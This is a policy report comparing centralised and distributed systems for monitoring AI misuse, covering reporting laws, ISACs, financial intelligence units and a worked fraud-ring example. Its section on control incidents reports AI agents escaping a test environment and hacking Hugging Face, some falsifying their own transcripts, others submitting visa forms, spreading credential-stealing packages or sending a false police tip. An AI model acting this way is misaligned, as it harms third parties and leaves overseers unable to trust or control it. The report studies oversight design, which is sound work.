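# Centralised and Distributed Systems for Monitoring AI Misuse Across an Economy

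## What is being monitored, and what do "centralised" and "distributed" mean here?

AI misuse monitoring means detecting when people use AI to cause harm and informing someone who can act on it. These harms include fraud, hacking, surveillance of dissidents and weapons research. Companies that develop AI models do much of this work by scanning conversations, investigating suspicious accounts and banning offenders. But offenders rarely use only one company's services. A fraudster may write a message with a chatbot, send it over a messaging app and collect the money through a bank, leaving each firm with only part of the record.

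One national body could gather evidence of AI misuse from the whole economy, firms could keep their own records and share findings with one another, or each industry could do its own monitoring. The public record on AI misuse is short. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) came only two years after the company's first report of that kind. Much of the evidence on which arrangement works best therefore comes from older systems for dealing with cyber attacks, financial crime and payment fraud.

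### Misuse and control incidents

In AI misuse, a person or group uses an AI system to cause harm, whereas in a control incident, an AI system takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break limits its operator set.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US standards, signals intelligence and cybersecurity agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA), defines an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If a criminal hides a command in a web page and someone's AI agent follows it (prompt injection), the agencies treat the agent's action as instructed. The episode therefore belongs with misuse, even though the agent's owner did not want it.

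*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a clear case of a control incident. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

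Misuse and control incidents can look alike from outside. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect runaway AI from public sources, sorts cases by whether the threat actor is a human or the AI itself, but the experts interviewed for it thought an agent's traffic was hard to tell apart from ordinary automated traffic. A bank that notices an odd payment cannot know at first whether a thief or a malfunctioning agent sent it. Reporting channels can mix the two as well. According to Hoefer, the process that the White House's AI task force is designing covers breaches, hacks and other incidents. A body set up to monitor misuse should therefore expect to receive reports of control incidents. The difference still matters for design, because the operator's own logs usually hold most of the evidence of a control incident, while the evidence of a fraud is spread across half a dozen organisations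 that may never have dealt with one another.

### Who sees which traces

AI developers have the closest view of how their models are used because they hold the prompts, the model's answers and account details such as email addresses, payment cards and login IP addresses. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a China-based studio that used Claude to build over 20 dating apps and to pose as people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 AI personas talking with at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026.

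However, a developer sees only its own service. In another of Anthropic's cases, a platform for life-science researchers used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Its operators also used a zero-data-retention service, under which the provider keeps no copy of the conversation. OpenAI had already reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that offenders increasingly appeared to use several models.

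Developers also differ in what they publicly commit to monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the published safety frameworks of eleven companies. Seven explicitly mention monitoring users, but only two, Microsoft's and Nvidia's, describe a way to track a model's outputs or applications downstream. Companies can do more monitoring than their frameworks describe. Anthropic's framework is among the four that don't explicitly mention user monitoring, though its casebook consists of investigations into users.

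Cloud providers rent out the computers on which many models run, so they know who is paying for how much computing, and when. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes three things they could monitor. They could check customers' identities, but critics have called such checks incompatible with privacy rules. They could inspect content on the models they host, ideally keeping logs only when a very precise filter detects a particular kind of misuse. They could also look for unusual patterns of computation, such as someone running a model for a very long time to find software vulnerabilities, though it is uncertain whether such a job would stand out from legitimate heavy use.

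Deployers, the firms that build products on another company's model, see a different part of the activity. *Signals in the Noise* explains that when a company runs an AI agent in the cloud, the model provider logs a call for each reasoning step, and the company's own systems record each use of a tool. The provider may therefore see an agent decide to send an email, but only the deployer has a record that it was sent.

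The remaining witnesses may not know that AI is involved. Banks see transfers, and they know the legal name behind an account because the law requires them to check identities. Many online services know their users only by pseudonyms, which *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) identifies as an obstacle to holding anyone accountable for what an agent does. Telecoms firms see which numbers call which, and for how long. Social networks and messaging platforms see profiles, advertisements and, where encryption does not prevent it, messages. Victims know what the caller said and what they lost. Police learn what victims choose to report, and can use legal powers to demand information from the others.

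Reports from people matter even where software does most of the monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The figure applies only loosely to misuse, because those incidents were service faults, which users have every reason to report. Victims of fraud are often ashamed, and the target of a covert surveillance tool may never find out.

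### The model on the offender's own machine

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can then download and run the model. If an offender runs it on a private computer, neither the developer nor a cloud provider can see the prompts or answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that after the download there is no central place from which to observe use, and no way to recall the model. Safeguards do not make up for this, because users can remove them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of text models that people have tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Many users lack the skill or the motive to do so, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, but highly motivated offenders may have both, and they are the people a monitor wants to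 find.

Offenders already work this way. Anthropic banned a user who had used Claude to engineer a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering roughly 25 million SIM cards. The ban ended Claude's engineering help, but the platform kept running because it used a model on its operators' own premises. A ChatGPT user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a smear campaign against a Japanese politician, and the model refused. Some weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. The user's other documents described using locally run Chinese models.

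Criminals may find further uses for AI. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available local models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They want incident reporting to cover far more than the leading laboratories.

Developers can still gather some indirect signals. They can embed a fingerprint in a model so that investigators can trace modified copies to their source, watch the modified versions that people post publicly, and treat abuse of similar hosted models as a hint of what happens offline. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* rates these as partial at best, and notes that fingerprints and watermarks are harder to sustain once the weights are out. No monitoring system, centralised or distributed, can recover a trace that nobody recorded. How much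 evidence is lost depends on the crime. A fraudster with a private model still has to reach a victim and move money, but somebody who uses one to study toxins may leave no outside trace until they order materials, or later.

### Four functions and four designs

Monitoring consists of four functions. Intake is receiving reports or data, and storage is keeping them. Analysis is comparing records to work out what happened and who did it. Response is any action that follows, such as closing an account, freezing a payment, warning the public or making an arrest.

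Each function can be carried out by one body or by many, so centralisation is a matter of degree. One country could run a single web form that forwards every report to the relevant regulator, which would centralise intake and nothing else. Another could set up a central analysis team that stores no data and queries databases kept by firms. Calling either system "centralised" would leave unclear which functions are central. The table shows who carries out each function in the four most common designs. A node is any body that monitors its own part of the economy, such as a firm, a sector centre or a regulator.

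| Design | Intake | Storage | Analysis | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | One national body | The same body | The same body | Mostly firms and police, on the hub's leads |
| Sector-level | A monitor for each sector | Each sector | Each sector, with little or no sharing between sectors | Firms and regulators in that sector |
| Federated | Each node | Each node | Each node, with shared findings, queries or models under common rules | Each node |
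| Mixed | Often central | Usually the nodes | Central, shared or both | Mostly the nodes |

A central hub may receive only the reports that firms decide to file, or it may take in raw records on every customer. The second kind could find links that no firm suspected, but it would also hold records on a very large number of innocent people. A drawback of a federated design is that its nodes need shared definitions to compare findings. Sidhu and colleagues found that existing frameworks for AI incidents differ in their definitions, their classifications and what they record.

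### Four older systems

A computer emergency response team (CERT) collects reports of cyber incidents and helps to handle them. Many countries have a national CERT, and universities and companies run their own, so CERTs are examples of both centralised and distributed handling. AI misuse reports differ because they usually concern a person, whereas a software flaw is the same in every copy and a CERT can publish the fix without naming anyone.

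An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is the closest existing equivalent to the sector-level design. It is usually an industry-run body through which firms in one sector exchange threat information. ISAC members mostly warn each other about outside attackers, whereas an AI developer that reports misuse is describing its own customer and, often, a failure of its own safeguards.

A financial intelligence unit (FIU) is the national body to which banks must send a suspicious activity report when they suspect crime. It is the closest established system to a hub. Unlike a payment, however, a prompt has no amount, date or pair of named parties. A request for a persuasive letter may come from a charity or a swindler, and Anthropic concluded that in technical biology a classifier cannot reliably tell what the user intends.

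A payment network carries payments between many banks, so it has data on flows that no single bank can see. It is the best available test of whether pooled data catches more fraud. It has this advantage because every payment on the network must pass through it, whereas no comparable system carries the prompts sent to all AI firms. Cardholders also dispute false charges, which reveals errors in the network's fraud detection. AI developers receive no comparable regular reports of the crimes their models assisted.

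### A fraud ring, piece by piece

A hypothetical fraud ring phones elderly people, using the cloned voice of a grandchild to ask for bail money. The ring has accounts at four AI firms. It uses chatbots from three of them to write call scripts, translate and keep a running list of targets, and it uses the fourth firm's service to clone voices. The victims' money goes to accounts at two banks held by money mules, who pass stolen money along for a fee.

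The first chatbot firm sees a request for a scene in which a young man begs his grandmother for help, which a screenwriter might also make. The second sees short texts to translate. The third sees a list of names, ages and sums, and has the most reason to be suspicious. The voice firm has half a minute of somebody's speech and a few dozen generated sentences. A telecoms firm sees new numbers making many short calls. Each bank sees a new account that receives transfers from pensioners and is emptied within the hour. The victims know the voice they heard, the caller's number and the account they paid, and the police have scattered complaints from different towns.

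Now suppose the ring made two mistakes. It registered at all three chatbots with the same phone number, and it paid the voice firm with a money mule's card from the first bank.

If the hub relies on reports, the banks and the third chatbot firm file them, and an analyst may link the two mule accounts through victims who paid into both. The analyst can't match the card, because the voice firm saw nothing odd and sent no report. A hub that held everyone's raw records would match it at once.

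Under a sector-level design, the AI firms' centre could use the phone number to link the three chatbot accounts, and the banks' centre could link the mules. Each centre would close its half of the case without learning about the other half.

In a federated network, the first bank could send the card number, perhaps in scrambled form, to the other nodes and ask who has seen it. The voice firm would find a match in an account that it had no reason to report until the bank asked. For this to work, the banks and AI firms must belong to the same network, use the same format, have a legal right to answer, and employ someone to answer before the money is gone. In a mixed design, a national desk might take reports from banks and victims, and its analysts might put the same question to the firms, which would keep their own records.

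The real cases look most like an informal version of the federated design. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based network that ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation schemes. The investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, and OpenAI later passed signals to industry partners and the authorities. OpenAI inferred from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could not verify any victim's losses, which is the kind of information a bank would have. One successful lead is also little evidence of how many rings went unreported.

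If the invented ring moved its scripts and voice cloning to its own computers, none of the four AI firms would see its activity, and there would be no card payment. The banks, the telecoms firm and the victims would still have the same information as before, and every monitoring design would have to start from that information.

### Criteria for comparing the designs

The first consideration is detection, which covers how much harm a design finds, how quickly, and how many innocent people it flags. The number of reports is a poor measure of this. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a raw incident count depends on people's readiness to report and the amount of AI in use, as well as the rate of harm per use. If reports to a new hub double in a year, the hub may have found more crime or may only have become better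 known.

Report quality is a separate matter, because firms that fear blame may file late, vague or excessive reports to protect themselves. Resilience concerns what still works when a monitor fails or loses its budget. Monitors are also targets for attack, because thieves and spies would like to read their data and offenders would like to falsify it.

The last two criteria concern the monitors themselves. Capture is the risk that a monitor comes to serve a government, an agency or the firms it watches. Surveillance creep is the use of data or powers for something other than their original purpose. Guarding against either can make detection harder, because the records that let an analyst tie a bank card to a voice-cloning account would also let an official look up a journalist.

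## Who collects reports of AI misuse today, and who wants that changed?

Most of what the public knows about AI misuse comes from the companies whose models the offenders used. Governments have begun to build their own reporting channels, but have designed most of them with control incidents in mind. When a bank, a chatbot company and a victim each hold part of the evidence of one fraud, they still send it to different places, if they send it at all.

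### What developers find and whom they tell

When a developer catches someone misusing its model, it usually closes the account and then decides whom to inform. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to do most of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty organisations. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities, although California's law on AI incidents had not yet taken effect. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, stressed that Anthropic's own monitoring had caught the attack, and cited this as a reason for AI companies and the government to share more information.

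The attackers had made detection easier by running the campaign through one company's service. Other offenders divide their work among several companies' services, as the life-science platform in Anthropic's casebook did. OpenAI's threat report of October 2025 described a Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts for video generators apparently run by other companies. Neither American nor EU law on AI obliges a developer to warn a competitor about a customer they share, so the competitor may learn of the offender only from a published report. The offender can also read that report, and has had time to move on before it appears.

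The largest developers have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with each other. Their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, announced the agreement in March 2025. The forum is the closest thing the AI industry has to an ISAC, but its members are a handful of very large firms. A fraudster who wants to avoid questions has good reason to choose a small voice-cloning service or a company that hosts open-weight models.

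### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers generally have 15 days to report, but only 24 hours if the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both set a shorter general deadline of 72 hours and use essentially the same definition of what a developer must report.

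That definition leaves out nearly all misuse. In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the legal research institute LawAI reviews its four categories. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control over a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Misuse would normally have to qualify under the remaining category, harm from a catastrophic risk, which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A gang that used a chatbot to steal $5,000 from each of 10,000 pensioners would have taken $50 million, a twentieth of the $1 billion threshold. The law also covers only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and most voice-cloning tools need far fewer.

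Even a report that met the threshold would do little to help anyone find an offender. The developer must give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and a short description. It doesn't have to give an account name, payment card or IP address, which would let an analyst connect one firm's customer with another's. California's officials publish an annual summary and may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but LawAI notes that the law doesn't let them share reports with other developers exposed to the same failure.

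There is a reasonable case for a high threshold, because an emergency office with a few analysts can read ten serious reports closely but might ignore ten thousand trivial ones. LawAI proposes replacing judgements about risk with a list of observable events, such as a model getting round its developer's controls or carrying out a cyber attack, and making each reportable whether or not anyone is harmed. The proposal would also let the state compel records and testimony, and require developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. California's governor has already ordered a review of the definition, under Executive Order N-9-26, to bring in loss-of-control incidents. Most of these changes would improve reporting of control incidents. LawAI's proposal to cover some deaths and substantial property damage to which a model contributes would extend reporting a little further into misuse,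 but only within the categories of catastrophic risk.

New York's law could matter more for fraud because it creates an AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. The department will therefore oversee both AI companies and banks, which see different stages of the same fraud, but it is not required to compare their information.

### The federal channels

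No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agents have broken out of a test, as Fischer and Presta point out. The White House has tried to fill this gap by instructing companies to report. President Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic told the State Department about its model's visa applications. The task force responded by telling all AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, a duty it called "not optional". Its statement is printed in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). Officials named no penalty for companies that fail to report and did not explain how they would identify them.

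The task force adopted its charter at a meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, will build the system through which laboratories warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are tricks that users play to get past a model's safeguards, so the system would collect reports of some misuse. Members discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting. The plan would centralise reports from laboratories but not from banks, telecoms companies or victims. Who should run such a system is also a political question.

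A day after the charter, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices*, their guidance on control incidents. In its last stage, reporting, they ask organisations to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. They also want organisations to set up inbound channels so that outsiders whose systems an agent has disturbed can tell the developer. They define a near-miss as an event that fell short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer notes that the guidance creates channels for sharing both incidents and near-misses with the agencies. The guidance is voluntary and aimed mainly at organisations that train or test powerful agents. It doesn't cover misuse, so a laboratory could follow every practice without reporting a customer who used its model to defraud people.

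Delay is a problem even where the developer holds all the evidence. One of Anthropic's test models sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer, and the police objected to the gap of about two months. Most of that time passed before the company knew about the tip, so a 72-hour reporting deadline starting at discovery would have changed very little.

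NIST has a broader view of incidents than the guidance suggests. More than 400 people attended its workshop in May 2026, and the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems, malfunctions, unintended actions and misuse. It lists information sharing, and clearer responsibilities among developers, deployers and users, as areas for future work. Both matter for the fraud ring in the previous section, because its traces were spread across firms that had no reason to talk to one another.

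### The missing AI-ISAC

The administration called for an AI-ISAC, a body for sharing AI threat information, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, well before it created the task force. The plan assigned the work to the homeland security department, the national cyber director's office in the White House and the AI standards centre at the Commerce Department, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, the agency for civilian cybersecurity, described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and gave no date for finishing it, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). CyberScoop, a trade publication that follows the agency, had listed no later story on the centre by July 2026, a weak sign that it had not opened by then.

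In the meantime, companies have a limited channel. CISA (2025) published a playbook in January of that year for voluntarily sharing information about AI cybersecurity among companies, federal agencies and international partners. It is meant to protect organisations from attacks and make AI systems more resilient. A developer could use it to warn of a hacking group, but it is poorly suited to reports about romance scams, because someone who uses a chatbot as designed to write persuasive lies is not attacking the chatbot. The planned AI-ISAC might have the same limitation, since its brief is "AI-security threat information".

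### What Congress might centralise

Several members of Congress want the law to require that reports go to a federal department. Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would make certain model developers report to the Secretary of Commerce. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* is intended to improve the tracking and processing of AI security and safety incidents.

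Three larger bills, Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

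The bills would therefore centralise supervision of the companies that build the most capable models. Evaluators who knew that a model could help with a cyber attack might press its developer to monitor users more closely, but they would not hold the bank transfers, phone records or complaints that show whether somebody had used the model in an attack. If Congress passed one of these bills and kept the task force's channel and the state laws, a large developer could have to report the same event to several bodies, each with its own deadline.

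### The United Kingdom

Britain has done more to centralise analysis for government than to centralise reporting. On 13 October 2026 Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. According to *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* (Constantin, 2026), it sits inside MI5 and draws on experts from the National Crime Agency, the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and for threats from hostile states.

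McCallum said the centre would give government "a single version of the truth", where different departments might otherwise offer competing views. The argument has some force, because a minister who hears from the police that AI fraud is growing rapidly and from technical experts that criminals mostly use old methods has no means to check who is right. Analysts who see the material behind both claims can settle some of these disputes. But if they settle one wrongly, a department that held a better view might find it harder to get a hearing. The centre would therefore need some way of recording dissent, which McCallum's remarks, as reported, did not address.

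The centre also shows that a country can combine expertise without collecting data from the whole economy. Its staff come from bodies that keep their own responsibilities, and nobody has announced a requirement for companies to report to it. It focuses on threats to national security, including terrorists' use of AI to plan attacks and the possible use of AI to make bioweapons. Fraud victims report instead to the national service run by the City of London Police.

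### The European Union

The EU collects AI incident reports both centrally and nationally, depending on what the company supplies. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as certain medical or recruitment tools, must report them to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. If a high-risk recruitment tool runs on a general-purpose model and the fault could lie in either, both duties may apply.

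The central part has a drafting problem because legislators wrote the definition of "serious incident" for AI systems and then used it for models as well, as Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. An incident qualifies if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Lawyers appear to read "property" as physical objects. On that reading, a hacker could badly damage a company's data without triggering a report, and money stolen through a scam would not count as harm to property.

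The Commission has tried to widen the duty through guidelines, which add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model. Its Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply, calls for a report when a model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to such a breach. This wording is useful for monitoring misuse because it could cover both a hacker who uses a chatbot and an AI agent that breaks in unprompted. However, neither the guidelines nor the code binds companies or courts. Bastians and Herbosch want the duty to extend to the other risks that the code lists, including chemical and biological weapons and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest of these to fraud, but a regulator would have to decide how many people must be deceived before the risk counts as systemic.

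EU regulators may share some of what they learn with their American counterparts under Article 78. They have good reason to do so when an offender works across borders.

### Other countries and public databases

In January 2025, an Indian government subcommittee proposed a national database of problems that AI systems cause in the real world, which would focus on reducing harm rather than finding fault. The government kept the idea in the AI governance guidelines it issued that November. The database would collect and store reports centrally, but because organisations would choose which incidents to describe, it would contain far less about offenders than a financial intelligence unit's files.

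Elsewhere, duties to report AI harms mostly run through institutions created for other purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Only 22% of the provisions it recorded were in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and obligations applied where existing regimes already reached, usually to deployers, platforms and supervised firms. The result resembles a sector-level system, though nobody planned it as one. Bank regulators already know how to obtain information from banks, for example, but the arrangement is weak when an offence crosses two sectors or falls in one that has no regulator.

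Schwab and colleagues also cite a comparison of California's law with the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found that neither has a way to add up related incidents that individually fall below the threshold. This may be the most serious of the gaps for misuse, because fraud, harassment and fake accounts do most of their damage through repetition. A developer that considers each case separately could truthfully conclude every time that it has nothing to report.

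Public databases collect incidents that these channels miss, mostly from press coverage. The AI Incident Database began as an attempt to give AI a shared record of incidents like the one that helped make aviation safe. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that shows a sharper rise in reports since January 2025. Schwab and colleagues treat both as signs of a trend, not as complete counts. Because journalists can only report misuse that someone has discovered, these databases are better for learning what kinds of harm exist than for catching the people responsible.

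### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 tested several of these channels at once. OpenAI was evaluating its models' hacking abilities when agents escaped the test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models. Bastians and Herbosch put the number of agents at roughly 1,200, of which 700 joined the attack. Some falsified the transcripts of their own activity. Nobody had directed the agents to break into Hugging Face, so this was a control incident rather than misuse.

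After AI agents escaped control and hacked another company, OpenAI told the public, published a technical report and allowed outside investigators to examine the case. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, received a briefing, according to an account posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Super Intelligence Force did not yet exist. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), California officials said the incident did not meet their mandatory reporting threshold. SB 53 requires a report of lost control only if someone dies or is injured. Even if someone had been hurt, it might have been unclear whether the law required a report, because public data don't show whether the internal model chiefly responsible passed the law's computing threshold. New York's and Illinois's laws were not in force, and their similar definitions would probably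 have led to the same result.

OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, though it is uncertain whether it had to. The attack caused no physical damage, so a duty to report depends on the Commission's non-binding view that serious cybersecurity breaches count as reportable incidents. The AI Act also applies essentially to models on the EU market, and the internal model was never meant for release. Bastians and Herbosch find a more natural basis for the duty in GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the incident and which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way. The AI Office then judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. In California, by contrast, the state received no mandatory report, and SB 53 gives the emergency office no specific power to demand a follow-up.

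The EU channel depended heavily on OpenAI's willingness to use it. The company did not report that in May 2026 its agents had flooded RubyGems, a software package registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. After an agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. It later apologised. A single national contact point would at least have solved the inbox problem, at very little cost.

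OpenAI had logs of most of what its agents did, but it still took outside investigators and a regulator's questions to establish what happened. No single company has such logs for misuse. The lesson that best carries over to misuse is that if a law requires reports only after a certain amount of harm has been done, the regulator learns of a case late or never, whether a person or a model was behind it.

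### Where a fraud report would go today

The fraud ring from the previous section, which used cloned voices and money mules, is a harder test of the same channels. The table assumes that at least one firm is suspicious and willing to report.

| Channel | Who reports | Who receives the report | Would it take the fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' threat reports | The developer, if it chooses | The public, and sometimes partners or police | Only the part on that developer's service |
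| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Developers of the most powerful models | State authorities | No, the losses are far below the threshold |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI companies | Federal officials | Uncertain, since the design is unfinished |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that train or test agents | The three agencies | No, because people directed the crime |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general models | The AI Office | Probably not |
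| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities | Probably not |
| Suspicious activity reports | Banks | The financial intelligence unit | Yes, but only the payments |
| Complaints to police | Victims | Local or national police | Yes, but only what the victim noticed |

The last two channels accept the case most readily, and both are older than generative AI. A bank's report does not have to mention AI, and usually could not. The country may therefore hold quite a lot of evidence about AI-assisted fraud in files where nobody can search for it. One modest reform would let banks and police mark a report when they suspect AI, though victims can rarely tell whether a convincing voice was AI-generated.

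### A hub, a voluntary database or the centres that exist

In *AI incident reporting* (2024), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for a central national function because individual regulators collect incidents within their own fields while nobody in government sees those that fall between them. It asked the science and technology ministry to begin by reporting the government's own failures and to build the capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to incidents, possibly starting with a pilot database. The proposal addresses the weakness that Schwab and colleagues found in borrowed channels. It would give Britain a place for incidents that threaten people but not national security, which MI5's centre does not provide. But the think tank mainly wanted to learn from failures, and a team that studies patterns of harm does not need the names and card numbers that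 a team hunting offenders would want.

American supporters of a hub have mostly asked for something less demanding. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a call by the Future Society, a nonprofit, for a national database through which companies could report incidents and alert the government to emerging threats. The Federation of American Scientists, which favours a voluntary hub, is among its backers. Supporters cite the federal systems for reporting aviation incidents and medical device failures as precedents. The comparison works better for control incidents than for misuse, because investigators of a plane crash or a faulty pacemaker have a physical object to examine and a manufacturer they can identify, while a scam message provides neither and its author is trying to avoid discovery.

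Researchers disagree about whether voluntary reporting is enough. After the agent breakouts, LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said it had proved insufficient and called for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, would require reports of near-misses and of incidents during training and internal use, with independent investigations of the serious ones. It would also pilot legal protection for companies that report early, an idea whose merit depends on how liability affects how open companies are. Two of its other proposals would also help with misuse. Rules on what data developers must preserve would give investigators records to request months later, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to its owner would help a bank that sees only the payment.

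IT-ISAC, the information-sharing centre for the information technology sector, replied to the AI Action Plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. It welcomed the plan's attention to sharing threat intelligence but wanted to build on existing centres. A good practical argument for this is that hospitals and banks receive AI-written phishing emails alongside ordinary ones, and their security staff respond in much the same way to both. A new centre would give those staff one more feed to monitor. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, offers some indirect support, arguing that recent failures in AI testing came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards several years old could have prevented. Even so, he thinks Congress could plausibly create a reporting regime.

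The argument for existing ISACs is strongest where the victim is an organisation with a security team. It is weaker for pensioners, who belong to no ISAC, and for cases where the key evidence is a customer record at an AI company that has never dealt with the banks' centre. Existing centres could fill that gap by admitting AI developers and exchanging findings with one another, which would turn a sector-level system into a federated one. A new AI-ISAC could instead become the AI industry's own sector centre, but it would also need to connect with the other centres.

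In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of international regimes to consider a broader question, whether the world should have one organisation for AI. A central body has political weight and avoids duplicated work, but it can be slow and brittle, and countries may refuse to join if its rules are strict. They concluded that the outcome would depend on the design, and that locking in a bad central institution could be worse than fragmentation. For the time being, they advised watching whether the scattered institutions were organising themselves.

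Their evidence concerned treaties and international bodies, which need the consent of states, whereas a national government can order its firms to report. Their warning about locking in a poor design applies better to a national system, since an agency with staff, a budget and a legal mandate is hard to replace. They also advised watching for self-organisation, and the evidence for it in 2026 is mixed. Developers pass each other leads, a tip from WhatsApp helped OpenAI find a scam network, and the largest companies have a sharing agreement. But the AI-ISAC had no completion date more than six months after the White House ordered it, and a company that had breached a government's health portal sent its warning to a general inbox.

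## Does pooling data catch more harm?

Pooling data helps most when several firms each hold evidence too weak to act on. A short calculation shows why, and simulations of bank payments also support this. There is less evidence from working systems, and a pioneering Dutch system closed in 2024 for legal reasons.

### Four weak signals

The ring that clones grandchildren's voices has accounts at four AI firms, three that run chatbots and one that generates speech. Suppose each firm gives every customer a suspicion score. Innocent customers' scores follow a bell curve, and the ring's scores follow the same curve shifted up by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. About one in six innocent customers scores at least one standard deviation above average, so no firm has much reason to investigate the ring.

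Two more assumptions make the designs comparable. The four scores are independent, so a chance error in one does not make an error in another more or less likely. Each design is also limited to wrongly flagging 1% of innocent customers.

A firm working alone has to set its alarm 2.33 standard deviations above the average score to stay within that limit. The ring typically scores 1 standard deviation above the average, so it trips the alarm only when chance adds at least another 1.33, which happens about 9% of the time.

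If all four firms raised separate alarms at 2.33, they would together flag almost 4% of innocent customers. To keep the combined rate at about 1%, each firm must flag only about 0.25%, which means a threshold of 2.81. The ring then has a 3.5% chance of setting off a given firm's alarm and about a 13% chance of setting off at least one of the four, only four percentage points more than with a single firm using 2.33.

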